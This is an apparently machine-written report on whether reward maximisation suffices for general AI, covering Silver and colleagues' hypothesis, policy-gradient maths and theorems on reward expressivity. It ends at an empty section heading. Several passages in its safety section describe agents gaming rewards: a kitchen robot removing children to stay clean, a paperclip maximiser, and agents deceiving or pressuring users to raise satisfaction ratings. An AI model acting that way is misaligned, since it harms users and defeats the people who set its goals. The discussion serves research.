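# Is reward the defining ingredient of general AI, and can systems learn without a human-designed reward?

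## The two questions and the terms they need

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at several board games. Large language models get most of their knowledge from a different kind of training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Developers usually add RL afterwards.

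Researchers disagree about what matters most for producing general AI. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four employees of the AI company DeepMind, proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could by itself produce general intelligence. Other researchers credit the prediction of data, or the network's architecture (its internal design). The first question is therefore whether reward is the defining ingredient of general AI. The second is whether systems can learn without a human-designed reward. In most RL systems, a person either wrote the rule that computes the reward or supplied the reward by rating the system's outputs, and it is unclear how much of this human input a system could do without.

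### What "defining" could mean

"Reward is the defining ingredient" might mean that reward is necessary, so nobody will build general AI without training on it. Successful reward-trained systems could not prove this claim, however many there were, because one general system that had never received a reward would refute it.

It might instead be a claim of sufficiency, which is what Silver and colleagues assert. Sufficiency is much harder to refute, because if a reward-trained system fails to become general, a defender can reply that the learning algorithm was too weak or the environment too simple, and the paper gives no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take. The paper also contains what looks like a necessity claim, that prediction alone is not enough for goal-directed intelligence because it offers no principle for choosing actions. Strictly, that shows only that prediction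 is not sufficient. Something other than reward, such as imitation of people who act, might provide a way to choose actions.

The last possibility is that reward is present in general systems and absent from narrow ones. Taken literally, this is false. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned from wins and losses, yet each trained copy plays only one game. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that learned only to predict text, could attempt a wide range of tasks. A defender of this version would have to weaken it, for instance to the claim that among systems that have already learned broadly from data, reward distinguishes the general ones.

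### Strong, general and narrow

"Strong AI" has two largely unrelated meanings. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), used it for the claim that an appropriately programmed computer really is a mind. In everyday use it is another name for artificial general intelligence, as Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* notes. This report is concerned with the second meaning. Here, general AI means a system that can reach many different goals in many settings. This is close to Silver and colleagues' definition, the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts, and it leaves open whether the system understands or feels anything.

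A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program can play far better than any human and still be narrow. There is no sharp line between narrow and general systems, so the claim that reward distinguishes them is hard to test, even in its weakened form.

### Reward, policy and return

A reward is a number the learner receives. It measures how well the learner is doing but does not show what the learner should have done. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its actions or outputs. It assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, and the system picks an action according to those probabilities.

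The learner aims at the total reward over time, which has its own name, the return. In the simplest case the return is a plain sum. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually discount later rewards, so that the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its face value. The return is what gives value to an action that earns nothing at the moment. A chess program may receive zero for every move and then +1 or −1 when the game ends, so it can judge an early move only by the result to which the move tends to lead. The price is ambiguity, because a loss after sixty moves does not reveal which of the sixty were bad.

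### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce correct answers or demonstrations that somebody has given it. Self-supervised prediction is similar, but the answers come from the data. The system learns to predict one part of the data from another, such as the next word of a text from the words before it. In both cases, the system sees the right answer even if it would never have produced it. A system that has only a reward must try an answer first, and it then learns only how good that answer was.

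Suppose a system chooses among three answers, to which it currently gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third is right. The network computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training changes the scores, and the gradient gives the direction and relative size of each change.

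If the system sees the right answer, the standard objective is to raise log p, where p is the probability of the right answer. The gradient on each logit is then the target minus the current probability, with a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The derivation is a few lines of calculus and appears in a set of course notes, the University of Edinburgh's *w6c softmax regression*. Here it gives

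(0 − 0.7, 0 − 0.2, 1 − 0.1) = (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9).

Now suppose the system receives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p itself, and the objective is to raise p instead of log p. By the chain rule the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the result is

0.1 × (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) = (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

The average reward step has the same direction as the supervised step and a tenth of its length. With a step size of 1, a single supervised step would raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to about 32%, while the average reward step would raise it to about 11.4%.

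The system cannot compute the expected reward directly, because it does not know which answer is right. Instead, it samples an answer and multiplies the gradient of that answer's log probability by the reward. This is REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of the family. Nine times in ten the sample is wrong, the reward is zero and nothing changes. One time in ten the system samples the third answer, and the update is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), the same as the supervised update. Davis and Recht (2025) make the general point in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning on answers the model generated.

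Practitioners usually subtract the average reward first, so that failures also have an effect. The average in the example is 0.1, so a failed try of the first answer now produces the update (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01). This lowers the score of the failed answer, but it raises the score of the other wrong answer twice as much as that of the right one, because the failure shows only that the first answer was bad, not which of the others is good. Averaged over many tries, the update is still (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

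A system learns almost nothing from reward about answers it almost never tries. If it has a one in a thousand chance of producing the correct answer, the average update is a thousandth the size of the supervised one, and the system needs about a thousand tries to get its first success. A system without relevant training may have no realistic chance of producing a correct long proof or large program, in which case the learning signal is effectively zero.

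Larger steps would cancel this tenfold shrinkage for a single question, but a training set contains many questions, and one step size cannot suit them all. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes averaging the gradient over only the successful tries. GRPO, another popular algorithm, divides the update by the spread of the rewards among several tries at the same question. In the idealised form of GRPO that Davis and Recht analyse, the average update in the three-answer example becomes roughly (−0.23, −0.07, 0.30). The table uses the formulas of both papers to give the length of the average update, as a fraction of the supervised one, for questions with one right answer.

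| Probability of the right answer | Plain expected reward | GRPO, idealised | Successes only, 16 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.016 |

The last column is the chance that at least one of the sixteen tries succeeds. Researchers call this pass@16 (pass@k for k tries), and it is a common measure of what a model can do when it may try repeatedly. Reweighting helps a good deal when the right answer is uncommon, but much less when it is rare. If none of the tries succeeds, there is no update under any of these rules. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, fine-tuning makes no progress, however sophisticated the algorithm.

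The two papers draw different practical conclusions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the supervised objective as the principled one and ordinary RL as a first-order approximation to it, which people use because they cannot differentiate through the sampling step. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain expected reward, because a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all of them, and the logarithm loses its usual statistical justification when a question has several right answers. The equivalence at the optimum also holds for classification. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes image classification with accuracy as the reward, then recovers the usual supervised loss by taking the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Training on examples and training on rewards can therefore share an optimum,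 but they differ in how much the learner finds out during training, which depends on what it can already do.

Reward does have a large advantage, though. A person or program only has to recognise success, without knowing the right answer in advance. A system that learns from reward can therefore discover and keep a solution that no person has found, whereas copying human examples gives a system little guidance beyond those examples.

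### Three readings of "without a human-designed reward"

A reward is human-designed if a person wrote its rule, chose it or supplied it through ratings. Learning without a human-designed reward can mean any of three different things.

They may mean that there is no reward at all, as with a network that only predicts text. The network still has a training objective, but its numerical loss compares each prediction with a known right answer, so this is learning from examples in the sense above.

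They may mean that the environment supplies the reward, as it does when a hungry animal finds food. Artificial cases are less clear. A game has a winner and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, but a person decided that winning or acceptance should count as reward. Rewards from such automatic checks are called verifiable rewards, and under the definition above they are still human-designed. The field's formal terms can hide this. Silver and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the agent's decision-making, and they place the reward signal there. Under their definition, a user's thumbs-up is a reward from the environment, even though it comes directly from a person.

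Or they may mean that the machine finds the reward, for example by searching through many candidate reward rules and keeping the one that trains the best learners. This is easy to confuse with intrinsic reward, which is computed from the learner's own state, such as its surprise at what it observes or the agreement among its own answers. An intrinsic reward is still human-designed if an engineer wrote its formula. It counts as machine-found only if a search or learning process produced the formula.

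### Five things people can supply

Removing the human-designed reward does not remove the humans. There are at least five places where they can put knowledge or preferences into a learning system:

1. Examples: texts, labelled images, demonstrations, recorded games, worked solutions.
2. Tasks or an environment: the questions, the rules of the game, the simulator, the tools the system may use.
3. The reward rule.
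4. The learning algorithm, including the network's architecture.
5. The criterion by which somebody, or an outer search, selects the result: which trained system to keep, or which of many candidate rewards counts as the best.

An experiment that claims to do without human design has usually removed it from one or two of these places, and the others still need checking. Human knowledge can also move from one place to another. In the image-classification case, the labels are examples, but they become part of the reward rule once accuracy is the reward. Similarly, a system rewarded for matching the answer key to a mathematics problem never sees a worked solution, but somebody had to solve the problem to write the key. The learning algorithm also shapes the objective. Davis and Recht show that the weights an algorithm puts on successes and failures determine which function of the success rate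 it maximises, so choosing them settles part of the objective, even if the choice looks like an engineering detail.

The selection criterion is probably the easiest of the five to overlook. A program that searches for a good reward needs a score to compare the candidates, and that score plays the same role as a hand-written reward, one level up. Evolution's criterion was reproductive success, which no designer chose and which Silver and colleagues treat as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. It is hard to think of an artificial system whose selection criterion was not chosen by a designer.

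## The argument that reward is enough for intelligence

The proposal to teach machines by reward is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* described a machine with one input for pleasure and another for pain. When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it chose an action at random and recorded the choice provisionally. A pain signal cancelled the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He did not think reward would be enough. He argued that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he also wanted the machine to take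 orders in a symbolic language.

Silver and colleagues are much more optimistic about reward than Turing was. Their 2021 paper contains two claims, one about what successful agents must be able to do and one about learning. Many disagreements about the paper come from treating them as a single claim.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects correctly for vision or predicting words for language. Silver and colleagues propose that a single objective could account for all these abilities. They hypothesise that intelligence can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward" by a decision-making system, or agent, in its environment.

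Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose reward is to be free of hunger. To avoid hunger, it must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It needs a memory because forgetting would leave it hungry, even though nobody rewards it for remembering. They think this kind of explanation has an advantage over giving each ability a separate objective, because it shows why an animal has the ability at all. It also explains how the abilities fit together, which is a problem for anyone who builds vision, memory and planning separately.

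The claim would be trivial if one could tailor the reward to the ability. An engineer can get grammatical sentences by rewarding each one, and in principle some reward would induce any given behaviour. Silver and colleagues accept this but make a much stronger claim, that abilities will arise from rewards that have little to do with them. They therefore expect the choice of reward to matter rather little. Their extreme case is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. It would have to recognise pebbles and pick them up, but to collect as many as possible it might also have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, open quarries and build a corporation. A squirrel that maximised its survival time instead of its satiation would also need much the same skills.

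The same argument applies to general intelligence. An agent in a single, sufficiently varied environment meets so many situations that it must achieve many different subgoals to pursue its one overall goal. On this view, even a reward for battery life could be enough to produce general AI.

The hypothesis concerns what a successful agent would have to be able to do, whether its abilities came from learning, evolution or an engineer. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent through learning. They reason that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its reward must eventually acquire any ability it repeatedly needs in its environment. The hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false if, for example, every excellent pebble collector would be generally intelligent but no learning algorithm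 could ever turn a beginner into one.

### The case against the alternatives

The objection that prediction supplies no principle for choosing actions does not show that the principle must come from reward. For example, a planning program could take a goal from its user and search for actions that would achieve it according to a model trained only to predict.

Defenders of reward also see a role for prediction. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton describes four steps in AI's move towards agents that learn from experience. The last step is predictive knowledge, and he equates knowing with predicting experience. The disagreement is over whether prediction serves reward or could be enough without it.

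Silver and colleagues accept that next-word prediction has worked well for language tasks such as grammar, summarising and dialogue, but they doubt that it is enough for learning to use language to achieve goals. A salesperson, for example, chooses words for their effect on sales, and someone coordinating the response to a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains.

Silver and colleagues argue that imitating people cannot be enough for non-human goals in non-human environments, and that a system that copies people may not go beyond the behaviours they already show. They do not extend this objection to all learning from others. A baby that watches its mother has to work out how her hand corresponds to its own, and may also learn what to avoid. They say reward could drive this kind of learning, with the mother as part of the baby's environment.

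Silver and colleagues argue similarly that a fixed data set is enough only for problems that it already largely solves. A system is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester, for example, from a large record of squirrels collecting nuts. An agent that acts can test and correct the knowledge that its current problem depends on, and can find behaviour that isn't in the record. This advantage is real, but the example is weak, because squirrels have had both the reward and the rich environment for millions of years without building a nut harvester. A data set that contained most of the world's engineering literature would also be a very different starting point, and we can't tell in advance from the argument how far a system could get with it.

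### From what the environment demands to what the agent learns

Suppose that an agent without social skills can collect at most 1,000 pebbles a day, while an agent that recruits helpers can collect 10,000. An agent that collects 1,500 must then have some social skill, but this is certain only because the example sets the limit at 1,000. An agent that collects 900 may have no social skill, even if it is doing its best. In general, if R(A) is the highest return that an agent can reach without ability A, only a return above R(A) implies that the agent has A. The hypothesis is therefore about agents that do extremely well, and it leaves open whether anybody can produce one.

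A learner may well get stuck below the threshold. A system learns almost nothing from reward about behaviour it almost never tries, as the three-answer example showed, and recruiting helpers takes many steps, most of which bring in no extra pebbles. If success required getting sixty yes-or-no decisions right, with no reward before the end, a learner that guessed blindly would need about 10¹⁸ attempts on average, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million attempts per second. Real learners usually do better than this, because partial successes often earn some reward and because a world model lets the agent discard bad plans without trying them. But then much of their success comes from the learner's design and the structure of the environment.

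The abilities an agent needs also depend on how much weight its objective gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a pebble that arrives a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 0.003% as much. Founding a company would usually be a mistake for an agent with this objective, so the environment would not require that ability. Silver and colleagues allow discounted sums, plain sums and averages as objectives, and these could require quite different abilities in the same environment.

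The claim that "any ability the environment demands will arise" holds in practice only with some assumption about learning speed, because an ability could take longer to arise than anyone can wait. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about that speed. They say the outcome will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in biases, and note that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their conjecture therefore has to be supported by evidence, and the paper's evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, which they call far narrower than the environments of natural intelligence.

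### Circularity and refutation

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), thinks the argument is circular, because intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, reward measures the achievement of goals, and reward maximisation is then used to explain intelligence. Roitblat compares this with the character in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton comes close to conceding the point in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), when he says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

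The charge is fair against that remark, but it does not refute the whole hypothesis. The claim that an agent rewarded only for food would come to use language is not true by definition, and it could turn out to be false. Sutton also has a reply to the charge. When the interviewer, Stephen Hanson, asks why the paper leaves out internal models of the world, Sutton answers that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. An agent needs a model to get reward, and pursuing reward is supposed to drive the agent to create one. This position is coherent, but it is a retreat from the idea that reward is the defining ingredient of general AI, because reward would specify what a general system has to do and something else would have to explain how the system does it.

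It is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis itself, because it states that intelligence "can be understood as" serving reward, and one can usually find a suitable reward after the fact. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, tries to refute it by arguing that the typical innovator can expect little or no gain from innovating, and that many criminals stay in crime even though it pays less than the alternatives. A defender can answer that these people are maximising something other than money.

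The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives this kind of answer to a harder case in the discussion of *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A commenter asks about a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes replies that pain is a negative reward, but that people also have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, and that the prisoner will talk or stay silent depending on which is stronger. This explanation fits either outcome, so it can't predict which will happen. It still has content because Byrnes attributes the rewards to specific innate brain circuits, which biologists could identify without looking at what the prisoner does.

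The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test, provided that researchers choose a measure of an environment's richness beforehand. Two predictions would then follow, either of which could turn out to be false. Agents with unrelated rewards in the same rich environment should develop largely the same abilities, and an agent's abilities should broaden as its environment becomes richer while its reward stays the same.

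### Hidden assumptions and the ghost of behaviourism

Roitblat also argues that the successes of reward depend on human contributions that the systems' developers overlook. In an earlier paper, AlphaZero's developers had claimed that it learned "tabula rasa", without human knowledge of the particular games. Roitblat lists what it was given: the rules, the format of the board positions, an output consisting of move probabilities, a search procedure that treats the game as a branching tree, and a setup in which it plays against itself. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. He sees a precedent in the work of B. F. Skinner, who trained pigeons to peck a lit disc for grain. Researchers found only years later that pigeons peck lit discs in a dark box even without a reward, so the choice of task had made the training look easier than it was.

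A reader's comment below Roitblat's article calls this a straw man, because the DeepMind group never claimed that reward works on a blank brain. The 2021 paper supports the reader. Silver and colleagues write that an environment may demand innate knowledge, as when a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and that artificial agents get such knowledge by design. They thus answer the charge that they ignore built-in structure, but they also concede most of Roitblat's substantive point, because the people who supply the environment and the learning algorithm may be supplying a large part of the intelligence. How large a part is an empirical question that the argument can't settle.

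Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among existing actions, not create new ones. For example, a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly. This is true of elementary actions, but an agent can combine them into sequences nobody has seen before, such as AlphaZero's new opening sequences in Go, which Silver and colleagues cite.

Glukhov similarly distinguishes optimisation from invention. He argues that an agent rewarded for reliable communication might learn to repeat its signal more often but could never invent block codes, which attach a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can detect and repair errors. His only support for this claim is that one cannot imagine it happening. Silver and colleagues could reply that the engineers who invented block codes were themselves agents pursuing some reward.

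Glukhov also thinks that *Reward is enough* repeats behaviourism's mistake of turning a useful training method into a theory of everything. Behaviourists explained what animals and people do by stimuli, responses and reinforcement, and he points out that these map directly onto the states, actions and rewards of RL. Skinner extended the scheme to language, and the linguist Noam Chomsky made an influential criticism of the result. If somebody looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting led to a reward for that word in the past. But the person might equally have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could not identify the feature or the reward in any of these cases.

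Silver and colleagues distinguish RL from behaviourism in one sentence, saying that RL lets an agent construct and use internal state. Glukhov rejects this distinction because even radical behaviourists accepted that organisms have internal states, though they regarded them as secondary to the history of reinforcement. Sutton defends the distinction in the AIhub interview. He recalls that behaviourists refused to talk about what goes on inside the mind, and says that RL researchers spend their time on the algorithms inside the agent. He adds that he has not studied the controversy carefully.

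Sutton is right about the field, and Glukhov has a point about the paper, which by design leaves the agent's inner workings unspecified. Neither mentions that Skinner could only guess which past rewards had produced a remark, whereas an engineer can log every reward a program receives and repeat the training with some of them removed. By running such experiments, researchers can avoid in machines the vagueness that discredited Skinner's account of language.

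Many people dislike the idea. Sutton lists their objections in his slides: reward is a single number, it comes from outside the mind, and it seems too small to express goals such as raising a family or saving the planet. Whether a single number can express every goal is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about it. Sutton answered the feeling that the idea is demeaning by telling Hanson that people have got used to being made of atoms.

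Lecture slides from McGill University on *Reward is enough*, the paper by Silver and colleagues, contain a friendlier amendment in their subtitle, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". The slides don't name a lecturer, but the course's introductory slides, *Reinforcement learning (COMP-579)*, list the instructors as Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz and Doina Precup, who divided the lectures between them. Precup co-wrote *Reward is enough*, so the amendment may be her own.

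The amended slogan fits the argument better than the original. The squirrel needs its abilities because it has to achieve a goal by acting in a complicated world. Very little in the example depends on that goal being a number that arrives at every step. If goals and interaction are what matter, a system that people steer with written instructions and that sees the results of its actions would meet the conditions, even if reward played only a small part in its training.

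### The era of experience

By 2025 language models had become far more general than any game-playing agent, mostly by learning from human text. Silver and Sutton respond to this development in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for a forthcoming book. They grant that RL agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models their breadth. But they argue that the shift to human data sacrificed a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They predict that data from agents' own experience will eventually dwarf human data in both scale and quality.

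Most conversations with a language model are short, and little carries over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that live in a continuing stream of experience, as animals do, and pursue goals over months or years. A health assistant could follow somebody's sleep and exercise and change its advice if it was not working. The agents would also act in the world through software, sensors and laboratory equipment, and plan with world models that predict the effects of their actions.

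The other main change is the source of the reward. Developers often train language models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, where a person rates an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences. A grounded reward can still come from a person. Someone who bakes a cake and reports that it tasted good is supplying one, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is prejudging. Other examples of grounded rewards are exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a fitness assistant, and the measured strength of a new material.

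According to Silver and Sutton, prejudgement usually limits an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. This seems right, but raters only have to recognise success, so a rated system can surpass their own work and gets stuck only where they can no longer tell good from bad. Grounded rewards also have weaknesses. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach the exam instead of the language. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a climate scientist agent based on the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but that level responds so slowly and to so many causes that it would provide almost no information about any one decision.

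Grounded rewards are still human-designed, because someone has to choose the goal, such as a lower heart rate. Silver and Sutton do not claim otherwise. They repeat the argument that a single grounded signal might be enough to induce broad intelligence, but acknowledge that an agent optimizing one such signal does not seem like an assistant that users can direct toward any goal they choose.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is a reward with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the agent's reward. The network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. At the lower level, the agent maximises this number. At the upper level, the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust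 the network so that it chooses or combines signals better. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

People still control the upper level of the scheme. A learned network replaces the hand-written formula, but the network learns from users' satisfaction, so this reduces the human work per task without removing the human design.

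### Whether anyone can design a safe reward

Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, and expected it to need language and social intelligence, for instance to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could just as well get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. He concludes that designers have to impose constraints from outside, and that the robot cannot learn the rule against killing by trial and error.

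This is not a very strong argument against the hypothesis, because a robot that could carry out such a plan might be extremely intelligent. It does undermine the idea that the choice of reward hardly matters, since many rewards might produce intelligence without producing a robot that people would want to use in a kitchen.

Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as the system learns. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton write that if the reward were adaptable, signs of human concern would change it before that happened. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and they accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They add that the time needed to learn from physical experience may slow AI's progress.

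Like Silver and Sutton, Byrnes expects RL to become far more central than it is in language models. In today's models, he writes, most behavioural tendencies come from pretraining, and a little RL favours some of them over others. He has in mind systems in which all or nearly all of the tendencies come from RL, and he believes Silver and Sutton do too. He disagrees with them about what the reward should be, which he regards as an unsolved technical problem. He expects such a system to turn out sociopathic, whether it reasons explicitly about its reward or has simply come to regard ruthless behaviour as right. Cooperation would not show otherwise, since an agent can cooperate out of calculation, without friendship or compassion.

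User satisfaction at the upper level does not obviously help. Users can report only what they notice, and an agent can raise the satisfaction they report by deceiving or pressuring them as well as by serving them.

Byrnes suggests working out how human social instincts operate and building something similar into the reward. He calls this useful research, not a plan. When a commenter objects that an AI might change the world faster than anyone could edit its reward, Byrnes offers what he calls a cop-out. People would give the AI social and moral drives they are happy with, then accept whatever it comes to want, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. The commenter answers that this has worked only because later generations could repair earlier mistakes. Byrnes agrees that his proposal would be an irreversible single point of failure, but defends it as possibly the least bad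 option. Silver and Sutton's scheme also depends on mistakes being repairable, because people can correct a reward by trial and error only if they survive the errors and can still change the reward afterwards.

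## Theorems about what reward can express and what agents must learn

Anyone who sets out to design a better reward assumes that a suitable one exists. Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single number covers everything we mean by goals and purposes. This hypothesis is about what reward can express, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that abilities arise from pursuing one reward. Either could be true without the other. Pursuing a reward might not make an agent intelligent even if people can write every goal as a reward, and an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become generally intelligent even if no reward could express certain other goals.

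The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this definition and the reward hypothesis together imply that solving RL is enough to build AI. They add in a footnote that it may also be necessary, because a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly. But a planner that had never received a reward could also do this implicitly, so their claim of necessity is about how one can describe a general system and leaves open how to train one.

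### A task that no ordinary reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the reward hypothesis. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Most RL uses Markov rewards.

Suppose an environment alternates between a left state and a right state, whatever the agent does, and the agent can take action a or b in each. The agent's task is to take the same action in both states. Two policies are acceptable, (a, a) and (b, b), where the left-state action is listed first. If some Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then a and b are both best actions in each state. Any policy that always takes a best action is optimal, so (a, b) and (b, a) are optimal too, although they fail the task.

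It doesn't help to ask only that the acceptable policies score higher than the others, without being equally good. If L and R are the rewards for an action on the left and on the right, the return of policy (x, y) from the left state is

V(x, y) = (L(x) + γR(y)) / (1 − γ²),

and therefore

V(a, a) + V(b, b) = V(a, b) + V(b, a).

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right.

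Abel and colleagues' own proof uses the equivalent task of taking a different action in each state. They show that no choice of γ or of the environment's transitions allows a reward to express that task. They also give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving that way.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Finally, they prove that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This is a difficulty for general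 AI, which has to work in many settings, because the designer may need to know in advance where the agent will act.

A reward that depends on history can easily express the same-action task by giving the agent 1 whenever it repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise. Adding the previous action to the state also works, and makes the reward Markov again. Abel and colleagues left history-dependent rewards aside partly because they are hard to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With only two actions, there are more than a million different sequences of twenty steps. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds a historical, computational reason for the focus on Markov rewards, which is that they suit dynamic programming, where the value of a state is worked out from the values of the states that can follow it.

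### When a goal is equivalent to a reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles on which history occurs. They assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if its preferences satisfy five conditions.

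| Condition | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Treating justice and happiness as incomparable |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, with the same alternative C | Delivering as much as possible within an average energy budget |
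| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety before speed at any odds |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step | Taking the same action in both states |

The four conditions other than temporal γ-indifference come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that every history h can be assigned a utility u(h) such that the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. This is enough to define a reward, because the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the agent's history. But computing this reward would require remembering the whole history.

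Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for memory. With it, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step can weaken a preference between two futures but cannot reverse it. The same-action task needs such a reversal, because the agent should prefer a on the right after a on the left, and b on the right after b on the left.

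The energy budget fails for a different reason. Suppose a robot's expected energy use must not exceed 10 units. Route A delivers 5 parcels for 10 units, route B delivers 6 parcels for 11 units, and route C delivers nothing for 9 units. A is better than B, because B exceeds the budget. But a coin flip between B and C delivers 3 parcels on average for an average of 10 units, while a coin flip between A and C delivers only 2.5 parcels on average. Mixing in C reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

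Reward can express some other difficult goals if it takes earlier events into account. In one example, an agent receives a random payment of 0 or 1, then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it should choose the amount it didn't just receive, so that the total is always 1. Reward can express this goal only if it takes the first payment into account.

The theorem doesn't require people to behave rationally because, as Bowling and colleagues observe, people can have a goal that meets the conditions and still pursue it badly. The theorem also applies if the preferences belong to a designer who sees more than the agent does. An efficient algorithm can turn suitable preferences into a reward. But the preferences are an input in every version, so a reward that an engineer computes from a person's preferences is still human-designed.

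Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) discuss these results in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They want the field to stop concentrating on environments at the expense of agents and to stop treating learning as the search for a final solution. They call the reward hypothesis the third dogma, but admit that it hardly deserves the name, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it has led to much of the field's best work. They ask researchers to keep using reward but to remember that a goal expressed as a reward must satisfy all five conditions. Completeness, for example, requires a walk on the beach and a breakfast to be comparable on the same scale. They also want researchers to be open to other ways of stating goals, such as logical formulas and constraints.

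*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes much further and argues for eliminating the reward function. It proposes that goals, constraints and a world model determine the agent's plans directly. Such an agent would still have goals and interact with its environment, the two ingredients in the McGill slides' amended slogan.

### One number or several

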